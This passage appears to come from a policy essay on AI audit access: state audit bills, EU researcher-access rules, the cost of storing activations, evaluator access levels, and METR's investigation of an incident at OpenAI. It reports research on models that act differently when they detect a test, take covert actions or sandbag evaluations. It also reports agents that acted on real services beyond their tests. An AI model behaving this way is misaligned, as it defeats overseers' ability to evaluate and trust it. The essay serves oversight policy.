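Business groups have objected that nobody yet knows how to audit AI objectively. In a letter against AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the field of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". They argued that it lacks standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for such complex work. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing, a witness for the chamber warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to "inconsistent or questionable audit quality".

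This point has some merit. The law firm Cooley points out that AI audits involve "complex judgments" about whether a model is safe and whether the measures to control it work. Illinois has told auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but if the chamber is right, hardly any exist for frontier AI.

A supporter of AB 1405 answered at the hearing that businesses depend on audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI. The comparison is useful up to a point. Financial auditors also make judgments, such as how many of a bank's loans will go bad, and this isn't treated as a reason to let banks audit themselves. But financial auditors have had decades to agree on how much evidence such a judgment needs.

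The California Assembly committee took the objection as a reason to act. In its view, the lack of rules about who may conduct audits and what standards apply had blocked mandatory audits, so the state should write those rules. The committee's chair, Bauer-Kahan, also authored AB 1405, so the committee was not neutral. Still, the chamber's position was awkward, because it complained that AI auditing had no standards while opposing bills meant to help supply them unless they were amended.

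The chamber's more specific complaint about SB 813 was sound. An earlier version of the bill would have given the job to a seven-member commission, and the chamber doubted that seven people could know enough about auditing AI in medicine, finance, transport and other fields. The final law has no commission. The Government Operations Agency must instead consider existing standards from established bodies and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

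The objection is weaker against a request for data than against an auditor's verdict. A count of flagged sessions is not subjective just because an auditor might misinterpret it. Good extraction also makes judgments easier to check, because a second auditor can read the same sample and see whether the first one's labels were fair. But if auditing standards don't establish how many transcripts a competent auditor reads, or when a competent auditor repeats a test, it is hard to say with much confidence which materials are "reasonably necessary." The bodies that write those standards may settle this question before the courts do.

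Cooley also gives a reason for developers to resist that is unrelated to standards. An audit report may show regulators where to look, and its findings could become evidence in a lawsuit. A developer that runs a new count for an auditor creates a number that somebody might later use against it, so it has an incentive to interpret "materials" narrowly, even when the query would take an engineer five minutes.

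### Researchers' access under the Digital Services Act

Illinois gives independent researchers no audit or research rights. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives them some, but it applies only to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated because they average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Researchers request data through a regulator rather than directly from the company. National regulators called Digital Services Coordinators enforce much of the act, and the one in the country where the company is established vets the applicant, then decides whether to issue a formal request. Researchers must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and commit to publishing their results free of charge. The data must also be necessary for the research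 and proportionate to its purpose.

That purpose must be to understand "systemic risks" in the EU or to assess what the company does about them. The act's list of risks covers illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public security, and harm to health or children. A study of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm fits this list easily, but one of whether an AI agent hides its actions from its developer fits poorly unless the researcher can connect it to something like public security.

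The Commission added procedural details in a delegated act, a regulation that supplements a statute. The act took effect on October 29, 2025. It requires each company to publish an overview of the data that researchers can request. Its examples of such data include users' engagement histories, records of content moderation, and the results of tests that a company runs on new features before launch. The last of these resembles Request A. Companies must also provide documentation, such as codebooks that explain the fields in a dataset.

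Published inventories would help AI auditors too, if they were accurate and detailed. With one, the news organizations might have avoided much of their search for OpenAI's datasets. But the company writes the inventory, and it might list "user interaction logs" without mentioning a labelled sample that its research team made from them.

After receiving a formal request, the company has 15 days to ask the coordinator to amend it. Under Article 40, the company may argue only that it does not have access to the data, or that providing the data would create "significant vulnerabilities" in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide.

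A company that has the data cannot ask for an amendment merely because of the effort involved, even if preparing the data would take an engineer two weeks. Almost every open-records law, by contrast, has some limit based on effort. The coordinator does check that a request is proportionate, but does so by comparing the data with the needs of the research. The company's costs could still influence the deadline, which has to be reasonable.

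The first ground may still allow a company to make part of the argument about effort. If asked for a total, the company might reply that it does not have one. This should fail if it has the underlying rows, because the coordinator could ask for the rows instead, or treat the total as an easier way to provide the same data. The company would have a stronger argument if the researcher wanted transcripts labelled for a new behavior, since those labels would not exist. Article 40 also contains no general duty to keep data in case a researcher asks for it, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days could truthfully answer that it no longer had access to them.

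An AI audit law would be better if it required a company that objects to a request to offer an alternative. Under Article 40, a company that thinks a dataset is too sensitive to send has to suggest another form of access, perhaps a secure environment where the researcher can analyze the data without taking them away. In most of the disputes over government records, the agency could simply refuse and wait for a lawsuit.

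If the company still disagrees after the coordinator's decision, it can ask for mediation. The formal dispute is between the company and the coordinator, so the researcher depends on the coordinator to defend the request. This protects a small university team from a large company's lawyers, but it also means the people who understand the research best do not control the negotiation.

The procedure is slow. A coordinator may take 80 working days to turn an application into a formal request, so an application from the end of October 2025 might not have reached the company until late February 2026. Any amendment or mediation would take additional time. Academics can usually accept this delay, but an auditor who has to report every year could wait about a third of the year for a single request to be issued.

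The first enforcement after the delegated act concerned a simpler right in the same article, which lets researchers collect public data from a platform. In October 2025 the Commission reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made this too difficult. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers in the same way. Companies had resisted access that involves no confidential data and little extraction, so researchers who want internal logs will probably meet more resistance.

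Article 40 gives a right to an AI chatbot's data only after a formal designation, however many people use the chatbot. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the 45 million threshold for designation. If a designation covered only the search feature, OpenAI could argue that ordinary conversations were outside it, although a user can move between the two within a single chat.

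Researchers have a more direct route to a chatbot that operates inside a platform the Commission has already designated. X is a designated platform, and its users can ask the Grok chatbot questions in public posts. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the act into how X had deployed Grok, after people used it to make sexualized images of others without their consent. A vetted researcher studying the same risk could ask for X's data on requests for such images and on how often its safeguards blocked them. As with the Illinois auditor's Request B, the question is whether X would have to count the blocked requests or could send the rows and leave the counting to the researcher.

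## Weights, activations and repeated tests

An Illinois auditor who asks for flagged sessions, or a European researcher who asks for blocked image requests, wants data that a company's systems have already recorded. Request D, to repeat a dangerous-capability test on an earlier checkpoint and record the activations, is much harder to treat as a request for records. The checkpoint may already be stored, but the test result and the activations will not exist until someone runs the model.

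### How activations arise

The software that runs a language model first splits the input into tokens and looks up each token's list of numbers in the weights. The lists then go through a series of layers, each with two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token's list separately. Both parts add their results to the list, and engineers call this running total the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to later ones.

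After the last layer, the software converts the final token's list into a score for every token that could come next. It turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. The weights stay the same throughout, but every token the model reads or writes produces a new set of activations.

A developer keeps the weights because the model can't run without them. It usually keeps some checkpoints from training, and it may keep the transcript of a conversation. While the model generates a reply, the software holds some of the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes, in memory to avoid recomputing them for each new token. It then frees the memory for other requests, and most of the activations are gone soon after the reply ends.

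### What it would cost to store them

Take an illustrative model with 100 layers and 12,288 numbers per layer for each token, and suppose that each number takes up two bytes:

100 × 12,288 × 2 = 2,457,600 bytes, or about 2.5 megabytes per token

A million tokens would therefore produce about 2.5 terabytes of activations. The text needs about two bytes per token, according to *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes a set of tools for studying one of Meta's models. The activations would therefore take up more than a million times as much space as the text.

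This calculation counts only one list per token in each layer, the residual stream as it leaves the layer. Lieberum's team at Google DeepMind also recorded the outputs of the attention and MLP parts. If those lists were the same length, saving them too would triple the total to about 7.4 terabytes. That total still leaves out the intermediate numbers inside each part.

The weights are small by comparison. A model of this shape with a standard design has roughly 180 billion of them, which fill about 360 gigabytes. The activations for 150,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, would take up slightly more space than the weights. Many of METR's transcripts were far longer than that.

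Large developers store activations on this scale when they have a reason to. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 million gigabytes) to build research tools for a family of fairly small models, and Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data to build the next version of the tools. Lieberum's team calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs less than a tenth as much as regenerating them once.

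Storing activations makes sense only when someone expects to use them again. An auditor might ask about only a few sessions, but to have those activations on file, a developer would have to save them for all its traffic. It makes more sense to recompute those few. Some researchers recompute activations even for their own work. *Llama Scope* generated them as needed because saving them in advance would have required too much storage and disk speed.

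An auditor can reduce the volume considerably by requesting only the data the audit needs. For one layer instead of all 100, a million tokens produce about 25 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone.

### What exists and what someone has to make

| Item | Does it exist when the auditor asks? | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a current model | Yes | Copy the file or give access to it |
| An earlier checkpoint | Only if the developer saved it | The same |
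| Activations on a past input | Usually not, though they once did | Run the stored input through the stored weights |
| A reply to a new prompt | No | Run the model |
| A feature found by an interpretability method | Only if someone has already looked for it | Choose or train a tool, run it and interpret the result |
| A score from a repeated evaluation | No, though the original score may | Rebuild the test and run it, usually many times |

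The weight file is legally the easiest item because it already exists, even though nobody can read it. A reply to a new prompt doesn't exist until the model generates it. The weights and the prompt together fix the probability of every possible reply, but if that meant the replies already existed, a developer would already possess every essay and computer program its model could write, which is absurd. Arguing that they do exist would resemble the data journalists' argument in the gun-tracing case, but a database query returns facts that someone entered, while a reply to a new prompt can contain sentences that nobody has ever entered or generated.

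Features are harder to classify. A feature is a pattern in the activations that seems to correspond to a concept, such as government regulation. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks each list of activations into a few components from a large dictionary. People or models then describe what each component seems to represent. Training the more than 400 autoencoders in Gemma Scope's main release took over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020. Running an existing autoencoder on one transcript takes little work, but if the developer doesn't have one, a request for features could be among the most expensive an auditor makes.

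### Is recomputing an activation a query?

The case for treating new computation as retrieval is strongest for activations on a past input. The developer has the weights and the transcript, and a fixed procedure computes the activations from them, so nobody has to write anything or form an opinion. The activations also existed once, when the model first processed the user's message, so recomputing them is more like restoring a deleted file than writing a new one.

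In a third experiment, on lie detection, Goyal and colleagues took stored transcripts from four openly available language models, each with 24 to 72 billion weights, and replayed each transcript through the model that had produced it to extract the activations.

The British test would suit an auditor well, because two engineers with the same weights, transcript and skills should get the same numbers, apart from small rounding differences between machines. The Swedish court that refused to subtract birth dates from the current date would presumably call those numbers new data. FOIA's query rule would probably not help either, because no database field holds the numbers when the request arrives. The DEA's map images had also existed briefly, but the D.C. Circuit still treated new ones as new records.

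The developer could reply that recomputing activations is closer to running an experiment. The software that serves customers is built for speed and normally doesn't save activations, so an engineer has to run the model in a modified program, on expensive chips that would otherwise earn money. Someone must also decide which layers and tokens to record. For their lie detector, Goyal's team averaged the activations over all the tokens in a reply and compressed each resulting list to 256 numbers, but another team might have done it differently.

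The choice of which layer's activations to extract can decide what an auditor finds. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe another model's activations in plain English, and tested it on a model with a planted hidden motive. The descriptions mentioned the motive when they were drawn from a layer just before the middle of the model, but those from a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned some of the resulting habits and not the motive.

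The developer's reply is persuasive about interpreting activations but much less so about computing them. If the auditor names the layer and the tokens, the engineer uses no more judgment than when running a database query on columns the auditor has named. The amount of computation required belongs under a test of burden or proportionality, and it may be small for a few transcripts.

Interpreting activations is different from computing them because competent people can disagree about the interpretation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the same research, warns that the descriptions can be wrong. One description quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente's team also trained models to answer specific questions about activations, and found that rewording a question could shift their evaluation scores by 10% in either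 direction. A legislature could reasonably require developers to compute the raw numbers and leave the interpretation to the auditor.

An audit requirement would also need to limit how much interpretation an auditor could do on the developer's machines. Anthropic reports that its tool generates hundreds of tokens to describe each activation. For a transcript of a million tokens, describing the activations from even one layer would take hundreds of millions of tokens.

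### Repeating a test when something is missing

Recomputing activations requires the exact input, including the model's standing instructions, the results of any tools it used and any reasoning hidden from the user. If a developer saved only the visible conversation, an engineer could still run it through the weights, but the resulting activations would differ from the original ones.

Charnock and colleagues point out that independently repeating an evaluation also requires continued access to the same model after newer versions have replaced it. The evaluator needs to control the sampling settings, which affect how the software picks each token, and to know whether the developer tested a specially trained variant. The software that gives an agent its tools and manages its prompts can change the result substantially even when the weights stay the same.

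Small changes in the prompt can also change a test's result. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked Google's Gemma 3 model to explain a short program. In 26 of 30 attempts, the model gave the wrong range for a function whose inputs were named "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. A developer that lost the original prompt and rewrote it from memory might unknowingly run a different test.

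The researchers made 30 attempts because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A model that succeeds at a task half the time will succeed in 10 to 20 of 30 attempts about 95% of the time. If a developer reported 17 successes and the auditor's repeat produced 12, the difference would not prove that either had misreported.

Repeating a test gives a new estimate of what the model can do but cannot recover the original score. An auditor who suspects that the developer misreported its result should first ask for the original transcripts and settings, which are existing records if the developer kept them. Repeating the test is more useful for finding out whether the developer ran it several times and published only the result it liked.

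If the developer has deleted the checkpoint, nobody can repeat the test on it. Retraining the model would be very expensive and unlikely to produce the same weights. A checkpoint that still exists can also be inaccessible, like the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

An audit law could require developers to keep the checkpoints they tested, the exact inputs and the settings. An engineer could later use these to recompute almost any activation an auditor needed, so requiring developers to store the activations themselves would make little sense. For the illustrative model, the records would take up about 360 gigabytes per checkpoint, plus a few megabytes for every million tokens of text.

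### Why evaluators want more than outputs

The main reason is that models increasingly recognize tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), published with AVERI, Miles Brundage's think tank, argues that a model could behave well during an evaluation and differently afterwards. If so, an auditor who sees only outputs might certify good behavior that occurs only in tests.

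A model's written reasoning sometimes includes remarks that it seems to be in a test. To find out whether such thoughts affect behavior, Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and had it continue from the edited version. When they removed remarks about being tested, the model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Old transcripts alone could not have supplied this evidence, because the researchers had to change the reasoning and run the model again.

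A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. Anthropic looked for signs of this in the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found them at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. These figures are less solid than the results for o3, because nobody can directly check what a model has recognized. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a similar measure on Claude Opus 4.6 by rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, which suggests that the measure tracks something real. They caution that it is useful for comparing tests but doesn't show how strongly a model suspects it is being tested.

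Apollo Research wants evaluators to get the model's raw reasoning, its activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and permission to train the model further. It also wants them to have access to any method the developer has for suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from rules requiring this access, but the experiment with o3 supports its central point.

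Its most useful proposal for a legislature is parity. If the developer's staff used a kind of access in their evaluations, outside evaluators should get something equivalent unless the developer can show that they don't need it. This resembles the principle of equal access with staff in *Typke*. Parity also limits the work required, since the developer would mostly share tools it had already built. The weakness is that a developer that never examined its model's activations would owe its auditors no access to them.

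### What auditors find with and without internals

Black-box access lets an auditor see only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box access also lets them see its internals. Recent experiments provide much less consistent evidence that white-box access helps than one might expect from Apollo's argument.

The lie-detection experiment by Goyal and colleagues is among the more favorable. They trained small detectors on transcripts in which a model had told the truth or lied on instruction, and scored each detector by how often it ranked a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no activations, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and the activations from one layer near the output, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer. Deeper layers added 0.01 or less on average.

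One layer provided nearly all the benefit, which is good news for developers worried about cost. But the detectors did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data, with an average score of 0.67 even with all the layers and transcripts. An auditor looking for deception in a real model would not know what kind to expect.

Anthropic tested its description tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. An AI auditor had to find this motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. According to Anthropic, when the auditor had no access to the model's training data, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. When the auditor could search only the data from the first stage of training,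 which contained documents describing the errors, it did well on its own, and the tool did not improve its results. Searching stored training data is an ordinary query, so in that case the legally easier request would also have been the better one. In a real model, the cause of a problem might not appear in any document.

In the broadest comparison, black-box methods clearly did better. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviors each, such as secretly favoring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, with up to ten guesses per attempt. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behavior in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target model's internals. With this tool, a second model wrote many varied openings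 for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

White-box tools helped with some models and hurt with others. On the easiest group to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained most effectively against confessing, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues found that misleading signals could lead the investigator to pursue problems that didn't exist. *How to train your model organism* (2026) similarly found that the value of white-box tools depended on which bias the researchers had planted. All three tools helped uncover racial bias, but one made age bias harder to find.

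Planted behaviors may be easier or harder to detect than those that arise by accident. Karvonen and colleagues therefore studied odd behaviors that models already had. They gave an AI predictor a transcript and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behavior. Three tools for reading activations, including a description tool like Anthropic's, did not improve its predictions. The researchers got the right answers by changing the prompts and rerunning the models. A complete investigation of one behavior, with 5 to 15 such changes, cost about $1 to $2 in fees for the AI models.

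Access to internals may be most useful when a model gives false reasons for its decisions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Some gave the true rule when asked, some gave a false one and others were not trained to explain themselves. An AI auditor saw ten decisions by each model and had to predict others. If the model explained itself honestly, asking it worked at least as well as any white-box method. If the explanation was false or missing, methods that measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several other white-box methods, including sparse autoencoders, did not reliably help.

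Human auditors have struggled too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test in which a team of three or four people had to work out which of five models were deliberately underperforming on capability tests. After 160 person-hours with prompts, transcripts and activations, the team classified only one model correctly. The activations pointed to a deceptive model that the black-box methods had missed, but they also raised false alarms about harmless ones.

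The team then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. It still classified only two of the five correctly, but training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every underperforming model. Taylor and colleagues concluded that this was the most effective method the team had tried, although it also improved some of the harmless models. For Request D, an auditor might therefore learn more from training a copy of the checkpoint than from a recording of its activations. No open-records law would give the auditor permission to do this, because the retrained copy would be a new model.

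## Letting auditors work inside the developer's systems

An auditor could retrain a copy of a checkpoint if the developer gave the auditor access to the right machines. With structured access, outsiders use or inspect a system under set conditions instead of receiving copies of its contents. The auditor might get an account on the developer's servers, a special version of the interface that customers use, or a desk in the developer's office. The developer then has to provide a working connection, suitable tools and some of its employees' time, but it does not have to produce the answer the auditor is looking for.

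Letting auditors work inside the developer's systems avoids much of the dispute over new records. An auditor with permission to query the monitoring database can count the flagged sessions for Request B without anyone deciding whether the total already exists. The auditor can also label the transcripts in Request C and run the test in Request D. But somebody at the company still has to load the old checkpoint onto suitable chips, explain the database's columns and help when a search fails.

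### Access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues divide an outside evaluator's needs into access to the model, information about it, and time. They based these categories on published evaluation reports, existing standards and discussions with experts.

In their scheme, an evaluator with black-box access can send prompts and read answers, and may also get the model's raw reasoning, checkpoints from training, a version that never learned to refuse harmful requests, and a way to turn off the filters that block dangerous prompts and answers.

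Grey-box access also lets evaluators see the probability the model gives to each possible next token, control how the software chooses among those tokens, and train the model on their own data. For example, an evaluator who can see that the model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 30% doesn't need to ask the question hundreds of times to estimate that figure.

White-box access gives an evaluator full access to the model's activations and to its gradients, which measure how small changes inside the model would affect its output. The evaluator can also decide what further training should reward.

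The information given to auditors covers the training data, the settings of the deployed system, the developer's own evaluations and its safety measures. For training data, disclosure ranges from a list of excluded topics to controlled queries of the datasets.

Time is often the scarcest of the three. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones. Extra documents help little when an evaluator has only four days to read them. Some flaws are also very hard to find without access to the model's internals, even with good documents.

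Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three levels:

- Access Level 1 gives black-box access and mostly minimal information, although evaluators learn a good deal about the safety measures they are testing. It might suit a minor update.
- Access Level 2 adds most of the grey-box methods and more detail about the developer's evaluations and settings. It might suit a model that is much more capable than the last one.
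- Access Level 3 gives white-box access and comprehensive information. It might suit a model whose release depends on the results.

The first two levels allow at least 20 business days, and the third allows more.

These levels reflect how sensitive the material is, not how hard it is to produce. Request A, for a finished evaluation report that someone could copy in a minute, belongs at Level 3. Running a test on an earlier checkpoint belongs at Level 1, but recording the activations would move Request D to Level 3. Request B has no obvious place because the levels cover tests of dangerous capabilities, not a model's behavior in everyday use. A legislature could use the levels to decide what an auditor may see, but they would be a poor guide to how much work the developer must do.

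### "Appropriate" access in the EU Code of Practice

Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Under the Code, this may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", but the Code does not list what each includes. Charnock and colleagues think the three standards correspond to their three levels of access.

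Charnock and colleagues base their case for Level 1 on several parts of the Code. Developers commonly let evaluators query a model before release, so such access already looks like best practice. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give outside evaluators access to the model versions with the fewest safety measures, and to the models' reasoning, for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should get the same access before release, because the costs and security risks are similar. Appendix 3.4 adds the system prompt, training data, test sets and past results, where these are appropriate to the risk and the method. It also describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

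The inference from Measure 3.5 is reasonable, but a developer could argue that the drafters wrote the rule for one stage and left it out of the other, and that an unreleased model is a more valuable secret than a released one.

More seriously, two of the Code's standards depend on what the industry already does. Charnock and colleagues believe developers could safely tell evaluators much more about training data, but they leave those details out of Level 2 because no leading developer appears to have disclosed them. If "state of the art" means the most that any developer has offered, developers can keep the standard low by all offering little. The 20-day period avoids this problem because the Code states a number.

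### What each level of assurance opens

Brundage and colleagues instead start by asking how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions. Their four AI Assurance Levels apply to a whole company, including models it uses only internally.

An audit at Assurance Level 1 lasts a few weeks to a few months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The company gives the auditor query access to several versions of one system, written statements, an organization chart and interviews with key staff. The auditor could discover that the model writes working code for cyberattacks, but would mostly have to rely on what the company says about everything else.

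At Assurance Level 2, the company also provides grey-box access to its main systems, samples of training and testing logs, records of how it allocates computing power, and information about past incidents. Over several months, at a cost of $1 million or more, the auditor repeats some of the company's evaluations and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use. This could expose carelessness or selective reporting of favorable results, but it would probably miss a well-planned fraud because the auditor assumes that its samples are representative.

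Assurance Level 3 gives the auditor white-box access to every model and authority to examine any system, process or decision for several years. Assurance Level 4 is for cases where the company might be trying hard to cheat. At that level, several independent teams make unannounced inspections, take apart sample chips to look for tampering, and rely on logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Brundage and colleagues compare this to verifying an arms-control treaty. They guess, with very high uncertainty, that either level would cost several million dollars a year.

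They recommend the first level for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels not yet feasible, but thought heavy investment might make the third possible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027.

The table estimates the work that would remain with the developer, judging by what each level gives the auditor.

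| Level | What the auditor does | Work left with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Access Level 1 | Queries the model and its checkpoints | Host several versions, make the filters removable, write summaries and attestations |
| Access Level 2 | Also trains the model and reads token probabilities | Build an interface for both, describe evaluation methods in detail |
| Access Level 3 | Also studies activations and gradients | Run a version built for research, prepare full reports, transcripts and descriptions of datasets |
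| Assurance Level 1 | Tests one system and interviews key staff | Host the system, write formal statements, attend interviews |
| Assurance Level 2 | Repeats some evaluations and compares policy with practice | Draw samples of logs, assemble records, recreate test settings, release staff from several departments |
| Assurance Level 3 | Monitors continuously and investigates what it chooses | Build and maintain monitoring feeds, account for all major computing use, answer questions for years |
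| Assurance Level 4 | Checks everything on the assumption that the company may cheat | Redesign logging and hardware so outsiders can verify them, admit inspectors at short notice |

At the lower assurance levels, the developer's employees prepare material each time an auditor asks. At Assurance Levels 3 and 4, where access is deeper, the auditor can get most things without help, but only after the developer has spent a great deal on building systems that allow it.

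### What developers offer now

Developers describe their own practice more cautiously. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers approaches that its member companies use or have considered. Outsiders may confirm a developer's results, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The Forum says they should receive "only the minimum information necessary" and that training data and weights should be protected.

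This sounds much like the Illinois auditor's right to "reasonably necessary" materials, but a court could eventually decide what an Illinois auditor needs, while a voluntary assessor has to accept the developer's view or withdraw.

The Frontier Model Forum says that assessors who repeat a developer's tests usually focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. Developers often find it hard to provide what assessors need to repeat a test, and repeating every test would take a lot of time and computing power.

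A cheaper option is to have outsiders review the developer's work. OpenAI did this when it tested whether someone could train one of its models to become dangerous in biology or cybersecurity. The test was expensive, so instead of asking assessors to repeat it, OpenAI shared its methods and records of the test runs with them over several weeks and changed the final procedure in response to their advice. Such a review is a sensible way to improve a test, but it is a weaker check on the result because, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, it cannot catch mistakes that appear only when someone runs the test.

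### Which kinds of access are risky

The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, set up a taskforce to work out how outside access could go wrong. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, report on its three workshops with evaluators, security specialists and people from AI companies. Google supported the project. They identify seven risks:

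- Model theft: someone obtains a working copy, either by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers.
- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to make a similar one.
- Model manipulation: someone alters the model, for example by planting a hidden trigger.
- Safety bypass: someone gets around the safeguards without changing the model.
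- Accidental exposure: sensitive material leaks through a mistake.
- Credential compromise: someone steals an evaluator's login.
- Access persistence: the evaluator's access stays open after the work ends, and someone exploits it.

They add weaponisation, the use of the model to do real harm, as a possible outcome. Their matrix then rates how much each kind of access contributes to each danger. A high rating means the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it.

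| Kind of access | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Safety bypass | Theft, weaponisation, credentials, persistence | Reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Reading internals | Theft, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, safety bypass, weaponisation, credentials | None |
| Changing internals | Manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation, persistence | Theft, accidental exposure, credentials | None |
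| Configuration | None | Safety bypass, accidental exposure, credentials, persistence | Manipulation |
| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental exposure | Manipulation, weaponisation, credentials | Safety bypass |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Reconstruction, safety bypass, credentials | Manipulation, weaponisation |
| Tools and environment | Persistence | Safety bypass | None |
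| Computing infrastructure | Credentials, persistence | Theft, manipulation, weaponisation, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, safety bypass |

Hurel and colleagues call these ratings indicative and say some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their examples did not involve evaluators. The closest case is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Meta had handed over copies, the practice structured access is meant to replace.

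The matrix is more useful for choosing precautions than for deciding whether to refuse access. Changing a model's internals ranks as the most dangerous kind of access, but much of that danger disappears if the auditor retrains an isolated copy that the developer deletes afterwards. Precautions also create work, and Hurel and colleagues assign every technical control on their list to the developer, including interfaces limited to one task and logins that expire automatically. They assign most of the procedures and contract terms to both sides. Oddly, the list has no separate entry for model manipulation, although it includes isolated environments for retraining.

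The taskforce concentrated on what people might do with access, but in July 2026 the models themselves caused problems. During cybersecurity tests by two outside evaluators, OpenAI's models acted on real websites and services that were not part of the tests. According to OpenAI (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately turned on internet access but had not told the agents how they could use it. Irregular, a security testing company, had meant to keep its test offline but had misconfigured the environment. Both tests used reduced safeguards, which even Access Level 1 allows.

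On August 4, OpenAI responded by announcing a review of its approach to outside testing. The review would cover how OpenAI identifies riskier tests, agrees on their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolating tests, handling credentials, monitoring, stopping tests, and reporting incidents. The announcement itself imposed no new rules on evaluators.

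How well someone isolates and watches a risky test matters more than where it runs. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test that OpenAI ran itself, so these incidents are not a good reason to move all risky tests onto the developer's own machines.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of that attack shows what a developer may grant voluntarily. On July 29, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what instructions they had, and how they reasoned and worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the attack, and set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13.

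The scope was narrower than METR wanted for such investigations. The Decoder reports that METR had called for independent researchers to investigate serious incidents, or at least to review the company's investigation, and to ask how the behavior arose from training. The agreement left out the question about training. According to Ryan Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research, an AI safety group that took part in the investigation, the agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had spread, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

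METR took no payment apart from the free model credits. It could publish the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report contained more than a hundred verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the published version. METR states at the start of the published report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers learn more from this than from an unexplained redaction, but they still have to trust METR's judgment of what was important.

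The investigators worked in OpenAI's offices but could not search its infrastructure, so they had to ask for datasets. They started with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the agents' message board. After they asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries. The investigators also interviewed nine researchers in some depth.

On August 3, METR proposed a broader data collection that would show whether it had seen all the relevant activity. OpenAI said this would take substantial additional time and preferred to continue with the existing data. METR then tested how complete those data were by drawing messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. It could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack to a transcript it had. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that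 METR had about 30% of the activity.

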